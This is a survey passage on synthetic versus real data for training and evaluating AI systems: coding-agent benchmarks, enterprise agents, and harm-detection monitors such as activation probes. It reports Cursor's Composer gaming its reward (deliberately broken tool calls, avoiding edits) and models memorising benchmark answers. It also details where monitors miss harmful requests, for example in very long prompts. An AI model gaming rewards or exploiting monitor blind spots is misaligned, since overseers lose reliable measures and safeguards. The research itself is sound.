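None of these three studies measured how well the resulting models serve users, and the benchmark gains were uneven. With SmolLM2 as the generator, rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a test of questions about short passages, by 18.72 points. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-benchmark average. The average gain over DCLM for all four formats with this generator was 2.8 points. Each page rewritten as a table ends with a question about the table, so part of the improvement may come from practice at the kind of task the benchmark tests. Niklaus and colleagues warn that "benchmark-format alignment" is different from better data in general. They also checked for leaked test questions and found slightly fewer in the rewritten text than in the web pages.

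The same models fell behind on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene, the model trained on the table format scored 7.66 and the one trained on DCLM scored 9.25. Mixing in web text restored some of this ability. A developer who chose training data by the average score would still pick tables over plain web text, and would get a model better at questions about passages but worse at ordinary scenes. As with the two message sorters, the better choice depends on the mix of requests in deployment, which the 12 benchmarks were not chosen to match.

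Training data that is closer to the target isn't always better either. Kang and colleagues found that Common Crawl matched the word frequencies of their test sets most closely, yet mixtures with synthetic text did better. *BeyondWeb* reports that only 2.7% of web data was conversational, although chat is a major use of language models. Adding more conversational text helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Realistic surfaces similarly helped the factory detectors only up to a point.

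A company could run the missing experiment by pretraining one model on web text and another on a mixture of web and machine-written text, giving both the same chat training, and comparing their answers to a random sample of real requests. An outside laboratory could train both models but could not compare them on such a sample.

### Generated data for company agents

Developers also generate data for agents that work inside companies, where real records are private. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) makes training examples from the formal descriptions of a company's software interfaces. It never runs the software, because safe test copies rarely exist and an agent experimenting on a live system could damage records. It checks each example roughly as a compiler checks code. This can catch a missing field, but it can't show what the live system would have returned or whether the action was what an employee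 wanted.

*Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) describes software that invents a company. It keeps a single master record of every fact about the company so that dozens of simulated business systems agree with one another. There is no real company to compare the records against, so a detector searches them for known signs of fake data, such as timestamps that advance in identical steps. Passing this test rules out some obvious flaws but doesn't show that the records resemble those of a real company. The agreement between systems may itself be unrealistic, since MIT's data warehouse contains look-alike tables and undocumented links.

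*WinSyn* (Sutradhar and Krishnaswamy, 2026) generates emails for testing agents from simulated projects that last several months and involve up to 25 employees. Sutradhar and Krishnaswamy deliberately scatter information across messages and make some of it ambiguous. They conclude that question-answering agents need more work before companies deploy them. Invented emails have the same limitation as Pillai's invented data warehouse, so a good result on them would be weaker evidence than a poor one.

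*Agent-R²* (2026) extracts office tasks from web text and attaches authentic public files instead of generated ones. A model then writes the instructions and marking criteria, and another model scores the agent's finished documents during training. Although the files are real, the agent learns to meet the scoring model's standards, which may differ from those of the people who need the documents.

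These checks all rely on invented or public material. That is a reason for caution, because the agent ReFoRCE scored far lower on private company warehouses than on the public benchmark built to resemble them. Hugging Face's *Data for Agents* argues for synthetic data but acknowledges that the field is "still more craft than formula". A company that wants better evidence could set aside a few hundred tasks its staff have already completed, train an agent with and without the generated data, and have the same staff judge both sets of results.

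## Coding agents on benchmarks and in daily work

A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. Coding agents are easier to test on real work than most company agents, because open-source projects publish their code and its full change history. SWE-bench and its successors, the standard benchmarks for these agents, use real requests, real code and tests written by the projects' own developers. They still differ from daily work in their scoring, their tasks and the wording of their requests.

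### How SWE-bench makes and scores a task

On GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, an issue is a bug report or a request for a feature, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in three steps:

1. Keep the pull requests that the project accepted, that resolve an issue, and that add or change tests.
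2. Run those tests on the code before and after the rest of the change.
3. Keep the task only if at least one test fails before the change and passes after it.

This left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It returns a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. Scoring software applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never sees. The patch must pass all of them, including a median of 51 extra tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

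One issue reported in Django, a framework for building websites, is that the login code queries the database even when nobody has entered a username. The developers fixed it by adding two lines that exit the function early if the username or password is missing. A test can check for the problem by counting database queries, so an agent that solves it another way can still pass.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Some tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required behavior the issue didn't describe. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. That version became the usual benchmark for new models.

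### What maintainers accept

To be accepted into a project, a change must pass the tests and also satisfy a maintainer, one of the developers who read the code and decide which changes to accept. In a study published in March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three of the 12 projects review 296 patches by five AI models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

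Maintainers can disagree about the same patch, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR then took the share of tasks for which maintainers accepted each model's patch and divided it by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's passing patches at the same 68% rate, this adjusted rate would equal the model's test score. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

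Some rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, so the tests had missed a real error.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after reading the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The reviewers also worked without the projects' automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. It is also unclear how the gap was changing. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points,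 with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had led the field on release.

Lenient tests can also change how agents rank, which the drift argument depends on. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and rescored the 30 leading agents. One agent built on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but moved from second place to first. Another agent built on the same model fell from 74.2% to 56.8% and moved from 15th place to 22nd. The original tests had hidden much of the difference between the two agents' software. But many of the 30 agents had almost identical original scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

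### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details. One task was to make the code-checking tool Pylint read type hints, and its tests imported a function called get_annotation. The issue describing the task never mentions that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that checked for features the issue had not requested.

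These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. An agent that solved all the tasks except these would score 83.6%, so the leading agents had little room left for genuine improvement. The maximum may be even lower, because some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may also be flawed.

METR's maintainers, by contrast, found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible, because a patch can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. But if unfair tests rejected more good patches than METR's small check suggests, the true acceptance rate was higher than the measured one, and the 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

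OpenAI's second reason was contamination: models had seen the answers in training. It used one model to question three others about the tasks, and each of the three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had introduced it.

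OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with 731 public examples. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, a system could score at most about 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. They may guess the hidden requirement or remember the answer, and some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

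Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in a benchmark's overall score. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra judge 150 attempts at 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The official tests passed 54.7% of the attempts. By the model's judgment, 18.7% of all attempts had passed wrongly and 17.3% had failed wrongly, so 53.3% were correct (54.7 − 18.7 + 17.3). That is close to the official score, even though by the same judgment more than a third of the verdicts were wrong. Such errors may barely change an average, but they matter a great deal in training, where each verdict can serve as a reward.

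### What developers ask for

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 agent sessions of software engineers using programming tools from JetBrains, where all three researchers work. They used a language model to sort about 14,000 user messages by type. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three messages. In those sessions, developers also asked the agent to plan, review, reorganise or run code. Questions about how the project's own code works made up 6.1% of messages, and general programming questions another 9.7%.

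This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. If a developer asks for one feature and then sends four short questions about it, most of the messages are questions even if most of the work went into the feature. Half of the sessions had just one message, as benchmark tasks do, and only a third had three or more. The labels are also approximate, since the three models that assigned them agreed on only about 76%.

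Slinko and colleagues then tested whether the format matters. They split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages, sent one after another, and ran four models on the original and split versions. Splitting roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the success rate. Some models did slightly better and others slightly worse, by about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

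This is evidence against one part of the drift argument, because the one-message format did not clearly favour the wrong model. However, the three messages together contained every requirement in the original issue, with technical details copied exactly. The experiment therefore tested the effect of learning the requirements gradually, but not the effect of a user leaving some out or reacting to what the agent has done.

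The researchers also added questions about the code to make the sessions more like those of JetBrains users. To measure the likeness, they compared session lengths (L), types of message (T) and the order in which types follow one another (R):

alignment = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

Each S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Splitting alone gave an alignment of 59.6. Adding the questions raised it to 77.8, calculated as 100 × (0.840 × 0.815 × 0.688)^(1/3).

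A benchmark can align closely with JetBrains users and still be unrealistic for others. Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to three public collections of coding sessions and found a different mix of message types in each. In one, most messages were short instructions to run something, while another contained far more planning. They conclude that no single distribution is realistic for all coding agents, and that benchmark makers should name the users their benchmark represents and measure what those users do.

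### Short requests and hidden requirements

Developers write GitHub issues for other developers, who may know nothing about the problem, so they tend to explain it at length. The average issue in SWE-bench has 195 words, while the first message in a JetBrains session averages 31. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe similar habits at Meta, where developers refer to internal tools and earlier changes without explaining them. One developer began a request with "the power search filter is not working properly" and then told the agent to look at a file and make the filter work the same way.

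Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with CursorBench, a private set of tasks from the company's own engineers. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks. The median code change, however, is 181 lines, compared with seven to ten on two versions of SWE-bench. In one example, an engineer reports that a process is marked as failed even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and points to a file and some logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs.

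Rewriting an existing benchmark's issues can make it more realistic. In *Saving SWE-bench* (2026), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang turn detailed issues into the less specific requests that users type to an agent, while keeping each task to a single message.

Shorter requests make fair scoring harder. Suppose an issue describes a feature for exporting a report and specifies the file format, the column order and how to handle empty rows. A user might type only "add an export button", and an agent could reasonably choose a different column order and fail the original tests. The shorter request is more realistic, but the tests now check details it leaves out, which is the flaw that led OpenAI to call so many tasks broken. In daily work the agent could ask about those details, or the user could correct it afterwards. A benchmark with one message and hidden tests allows neither, so its makers have to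 loosen the tests or keep the requests unusually explicit.

### Benchmarks built from developers' sessions

Three recent projects start from recorded sessions instead of issues. REAP is Meta's automated method for turning its developers' requests into tasks. It uses only changes that the company accepted and that came from a single conversation. Jha and colleagues also limited the first benchmark, Harvest, to conversations in which the developer sent one message. REAP removes the change from the current codebase, gives the agent the developer's exact words, and checks the result with tests that fail without the change.

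Harvest contains 132 tasks, filtered from tens of thousands of candidate changes. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them, with the top three within about one percentage point of each other. No type of task makes up more than a quarter of the benchmark, and bug fixes are less common than new features or refactoring. The filters remove vague requests, long debugging sessions, changes to documentation or appearance, and anything without a reliable test. They also remove every conversation that did not end in an accepted change, so the benchmark leaves out many cases in which an agent failed. Jha and colleagues accept that the remaining requests are probably cleaner than Meta's production traffic, but outsiders can't check this because the code is private.

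*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions containing 229,000 user messages, including sessions that went badly. The sessions come from developers on more than 700 public projects who had installed a tool that records their conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. In Claude Code, the agent behind most of the data, users interrupted or objected in about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%. Only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in the users' saved work, but this isn't a success rate, because some of the rest may have been useful experiments.

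The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to publish their conversations, so the dataset leaves out people who handle confidential code or dislike being recorded. Baumann and colleagues call the developers in the dataset early adopters and warn that the results may not apply to everyone who uses coding agents.

SWE-chat records what happened but does not come with tasks to solve. Lu and colleagues built a system called SessionFarmer to turn such records into a benchmark. It works in four stages:

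1. Group saved changes made within 24 hours of each other that share a conversation, discard unrelated conversations, and divide the rest into pieces of work with one goal each.
2. Rebuild the software environment in which the developer worked.
3. Write a single description of the task from everything the developer asked for, including later corrections.
4. Write tests, then check that they accept the developer's final code and reject versions with one requirement deliberately broken.

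CropChat is a benchmark of 242 tasks derived from 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat. A second set of 56 tasks came from a company's private code. Across both sets, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the developer said after the first message, and about 14% span several sessions. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software solved 39.3% of CropChat.

This score doesn't measure the share of daily requests that agents can handle, because SessionFarmer kept only work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines and left out tasks that need outside accounts or special hardware. The tests are also imperfect. On 30 tasks whose first tests had needed revision, 48.3% of one model's attempts passed the final tests, while GPT-6 Astra's verdicts imply that about 57.5% of the attempts were correct. If the tests for the other tasks are similar, agents do better on CropChat than their scores suggest.

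SessionFarmer recovers what developers wanted more completely than how they said it. Its task descriptions average 374 words, nearly twice the length of a SWE-bench issue and 12 times that of a first message at JetBrains. Harvest keeps developers' exact words, but only from conversations where one message was enough. Both projects gave up some of the realism of a session so that software could score the tasks.

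Lu and colleagues also had a language model judge whether code that passed the tests was good enough to accept. It rejected 2.1% of passing attempts on CropChat and 12.6% on the company's code, while METR's maintainers rejected far more, roughly half. The models were newer, which may explain part of the difference, and an AI judge may also be more lenient than a maintainer. The rate may be higher on the company's code because private projects have conventions that agents often miss, but one company's project is weak evidence for this.

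### Bugs made for training

Agents also need tasks to practise on, and real issues with working tests are scarce. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) therefore created tasks by adding bugs to 128 working Python projects. They used a language model to insert a bug into a function, rewrite a function from its description alone, or undo a past improvement. They also used rule-based random edits, such as removing a condition. If a change made an existing test fail, they kept it, and a model wrote an issue describing the bug. This gave them 50,137 tasks for about $1,360 and 20 hours of human work.

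A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted some of the tasks, and Yang and colleagues trained smaller models on its successful attempts. To compare the kinds of bug, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model separately on each, using about 500 attempts per kind. The model solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone improvements, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after random edits and 5.7% after deliberately damaged functions. Each score had an uncertainty of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three are indistinguishable, and the bugs did not have to come from a person. Machine-written issues also worked about as well as the original ones (7.7% against 7.8%).

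Studies disagree on whether real issues would still be better. Yang and colleagues' model scored about eight points higher than one trained on a similar number of attempts at real issues from the SWE-Gym collection, but the two projects used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained models on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith in the same way and found SWE-smith slightly worse, despite its much larger number of tasks. This comparison is fairer, although the paper promotes a large collection of real tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

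*SWE-Hub* (2026) suggests why coding agents might learn less from artificial bugs than from real ones. The failing test is usually close to the damaged line, and the machine-written issue often reveals the cause. A developer tracing a real bug may start from a symptom in a distant part of the program.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to produce bugs by accident, as developers do. They told an agent to add a new feature to a project and kept the result whenever it broke an existing test. Claude Sonnet 4 could fix 41.4% of these bugs, compared with 65.9% of the bugs from SWE-smith. They then took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on about 5,600 successful attempts and trained it on 1,200 more from one source at a time.

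| Source of the extra training data | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 49.9% |
| Agent told to insert bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| Undone human changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs from new features | 51.9% |

Training on accidental bugs produced the highest score, but it beat training on SWE-smith's data by only about seven of the 500 tasks. The same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%. On the 45 hardest tasks, SWE-smith's data did slightly better, with 21 successes in 135 attempts against 19. These differences are too small to show that accidental bugs make better training data.

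The accidental bugs also involved changes to more files, 4.2 on average, compared with 1.2 for the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. If daily work involves larger changes than the benchmark, as CursorBench suggests, training on accidental bugs could be more useful than the table shows. SWE-bench Verified can't settle this because it contains few such tasks and many of its hardest tasks have faulty tests.

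### Training on live users

Companies that run coding agents can also train on their own production traffic. Cursor first trained its model Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in copies of real sessions, with the deployed agent's tools and a mix of tasks based on common user requests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post on Cursor's website, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that such copies reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the agent. A simulated user would add its own errors, as simulated patients did in the medical trial.

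Cursor uses real users' reactions to train Composer. It deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, and converts the reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks it on CursorBench and other tests, and deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the data come from the version being trained. Cursor had earlier used the same idea for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each accepted or rejected suggestion can serve as feedback.

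Jackson, Trapani and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. They report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the company that sells the product published them without margins of error. The researchers also don't report a comparison between live training and the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the benefit of using real users is unknown.

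Composer exploited flaws in its reward even when it was trained with real users. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because there was no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

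Users sometimes keep bad code. In the SWE-chat data, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote almost everything, and 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. Yet Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines in the first group of sessions and 0.15 in the second. The warnings came from an automatic checker, and the projects may have differed in other ways. But if users accept more code when they check it less, a reward based on what they keep could favour code that only looks finished.

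## Monitors that flag harmful conversations

Users' reactions can show whether an agent's code was useful, but they are a poor guide to harm, because someone who wants help with self-harm may be satisfied with an answer that provides it. Companies therefore run monitors, which are programs that flag conversations needing a refusal, a warning or a human reviewer. A monitor checks one conversation at a time, whereas before release developers estimate how often a model misbehaves.

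One kind of monitor is a text classifier, which reads the words of the conversation. It may be a small language model trained on labelled examples, or a large one that follows written instructions. The other kind is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of the chatbot itself. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe takes the activations x₁ to xₙ from one layer, for the n tokens of a conversation, and computes

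score = (1/n) · Σ (w · xᵢ) + b

The term w · xᵢ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a learned weight, and b is a learned constant. The company chooses a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it.

The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation used by medium-sized language models that did the same job about as well.

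### Why the training data are usually synthetic

Both kinds of monitor learn from labelled conversations, and harmful ones are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts sampled when OpenAI built a moderation filter (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). Real conversations are also private, and a new product doesn't have any yet.

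Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's production traffic. The public texts were short, and many came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while production prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to follow. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that filters trained on existing toxicity datasets also fell short on real queries to an open-source chatbot. Most earlier work had relied on social media posts.

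Markov and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write their first examples of self-harm, and chose the narrator, time and type of text at random for variety. They also used synthetic text to correct an early version of the filter that confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised a combined measure of precision and recall on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

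Once the team had a large, carefully labelled dataset, adding twice as much synthetic text with unchecked labels made the filter worse.

### IBM's health-advice filter

A company may want to know when its chatbot gives health advice, whether good or bad. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained a filter for this at IBM. They defined health advice as an explicit recommendation about what a person should do. Their synthetic data came from academic datasets in three steps:

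1. Show a language model a sentence from the dataset and ask what question a user might have asked to get it.
2. Give that question back to the model and keep its answer as a new example.
3. Group similar answers, have a person label one answer from each group, and copy that label to the rest.

The answers need new labels because their content can differ from that of the original sentence. For example, one sentence recommended that health specialists in Georgia give priority to certain measures for HIV patients, but the model's answer to the resulting question began by describing a conference. In one dataset, only 18% of the answers generated from advice still counted as advice.

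Cheng and colleagues tested four versions of the filter on 5,000 samples of IBM's production data, of which only eight were health advice. The table also gives each version's accuracy on HeAL, a public benchmark of 402 texts. The number of missed cases can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Training data | False alarms in production | Advice missed, of 8 | Accuracy on HeAL |
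|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3.88% | 1 | 81.3% |
| Synthetic | 2.46% | 0 | 82.1% |
| Academic health texts, synthetic general texts | 0.70% | 3 | 75.6% |
| The same mixture, then more synthetic texts | 2.86% | 0 | 85.3% |

Replacing academic data with synthetic data cut the false alarms from about 194 to 123. The synthetic data had a more realistic source, because language models also write the text that the filter reads. People wrote the academic sentences for medical papers, online health communities and review sites. However, the synthetic examples did not come from IBM's logs, so they matched production only as far as one model's answers resemble another's.

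The mixture in the third row had the lowest accuracy of the four on HeAL but by far the fewest false alarms in production, the kind of reversal we would expect from the drift argument. HeAL's larger share of advice (60%) can't fully explain it, because false-alarm rates depend only on the texts without advice, and the mixture also had a higher false-alarm rate on HeAL than the synthetic-only version (about 19% against 9%). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the mixture did well in production because it exposed the filter to the widest range of text. About 93% of the production samples had nothing to do with health.

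Whether the mixture was the best version depends on how much a missed case matters, and eight cases are too few to measure how often it misses one. A filter that missed 30% of all health advice would still have about a 6% chance of catching all eight. The samples also came from one continuous period, so they may not represent IBM's traffic at other times.

### How well synthetic data train a probe

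Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare harmful conversations are, so a monitor with a high AUROC may still be unusable.

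McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and most of the test examples came from real chats and medical records. On the datasets used for development, the best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95. But in the final test, with a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, about 96% of the probe's alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using such probes as a first filter, followed by a closer check of the conversations they flag.

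Real traffic may be even harder, because the test sets exclude ambiguous cases. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting to the synthetic training data improved the probes significantly.

### The coverage test

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe trained on 10 to 590 of them. The main experiments used probes on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google.

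Each of the fourteen test distributions represented one kind of conversation. Six tested instruction-following, each with a different kind of failure in the bad replies, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user had supplied, or repeating the answer to an earlier question.

To compare how quickly probes learn, Checkervarty fitted a curve to their AUROC after n examples:

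A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. When n equals m, the probe has made half its total gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because examples of one kind do little to teach the others. To find out which, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind of failure on three versions of the same dataset: only examples of that kind, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind. The table gives medians for the generated data, based on fewer curves than the figures above.

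| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for half the gain, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples for half the gain, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the gain kept without that kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |

For every concept, a probe needed about ten examples to learn a single kind, so difficulty explains little of the difference. For high-stakes situations, examples of other kinds were almost as useful as examples of the kind being tested. A note about risky surgery and a chat about weapons both involve serious consequences, and a probe can apparently learn to recognise those from either. A needless refusal and a repeated answer both ignore the instruction but have little else in common. Checkervarty trained a probe on refusals from the same sources as the test data, and the probe did little better than chance on the other five kinds of failure.

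The larger number of kinds can't explain the result by itself, because high-stakes situations had four kinds and the mixture still needed hardly more examples than one kind alone. Checkervarty attributes to coverage 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following and the other two concepts. Variety, which domain randomisation supplies in robot simulators, is therefore essential for some monitors but adds little for others.

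A developer can estimate this before seeing any traffic. The developer lists K kinds of conversation, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind and measures its average AUROC, T, on the others. Compared with a single kind, the mixture then needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples. With five kinds and a T of 0.75, R is 3. On generated data this rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for eight of 13 kinds, so it is only a rough guide.

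### What more synthetic examples could not fix

Coverage also affects how well a probe can perform. When the generators received only a definition of instruction-following and one example, 590 training conversations produced an average AUROC of 0.71. Similar probes trained on the test distributions reached 0.98, so the task was learnable. With Llama 3.3 as the generator, AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 training conversations to 0.71 with 590.

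Adding a paragraph that described the six kinds raised the average from 0.71 to 0.84. A developer would probably see a smaller gain, because they would have to guess what future users will do, whereas Checkervarty wrote the paragraph knowing how the test sets worked. The description mattered less for the other two concepts, whose probes already averaged 0.88 and 0.89 without it.

The generated examples also had faults that better coverage did not fix. Probes trained and tested on a single kind of example levelled off at a median score of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept. Probes trained on examples from the test sources reached 0.99 or 1.00, and generating more examples of the same kind did not close the gap.

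Every probe in the main comparison also used a small set of examples from the test sources to decide when to stop training, so a developer with no real conversations might do worse. The test data were partly artificial too, with some refusals written from templates. The exact example counts are uncertain, since the plausible range for m spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that showed a gain. The order of the concepts is more reliable, because it held across the four generators and with data from the test sources.

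### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind could train the probes on its own traffic, and the harmless examples included real user prompts with personal information removed. The team trained on prompts from one Google product and tested on prompts from another.

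Long prompts caused the largest failure. Users may paste in whole codebases. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and in a prompt of that length, a 100-token harmful request makes up only 1/9,000 of an average over all tokens. A simple probe that averaged this way missed 13.69% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.03% of harmful requests in long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. A different probe, trained on long prompts, missed 1.34% but was 22 times as expensive to train. For the shift from short to long prompts, a better design gave most of the benefit of more realistic training data.

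Realistic test data were still necessary. When a monitor uses the highest score in a prompt, a long prompt has many more chances to set off a false alarm. One design flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts, which looks acceptable, but 82.14% of harmless long ones. The selected design flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.23% of the long ones.

The selected probe missed 26.25% of conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several turns, even though its training data included synthetic conversations of this type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 13.51%. The test conversations were also synthetic, so the miss rates for real users could be higher or lower. Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shifts remain difficult for both kinds of monitor. They got a lower overall error by sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash,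 but the margins of error were wide.

### False alarms after deployment

A company usually sets a monitor's threshold by scoring harmless conversations and choosing a value that few of them exceed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that this takes at least 59 independent examples for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless traffic will be flagged. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample would not give that confidence, because 0.95ⁿ only drops below 0.05 when n reaches 59. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 examples. More examples make the threshold more precise, but deployed traffic may still differ from them.

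Companies can watch for such changes with a drift detector. A common type compares a monitor's latest scores, for instance the last 100, with a stored reference sample:

D = largest value over s of | share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s |

If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a set limit. It needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

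Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this detector on a mixture of safe prompts that included general chat, code and creative writing. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% on uniform traffic to 23.4% on the mixture. After Leong reset the limit using a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The experiment covered one text classifier and a mixture built from public datasets, so the size of the increase may differ elsewhere. Making a detector less sensitive has a greater drawback. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a statistical correction reduced false alarms but caused more real changes to be missed.

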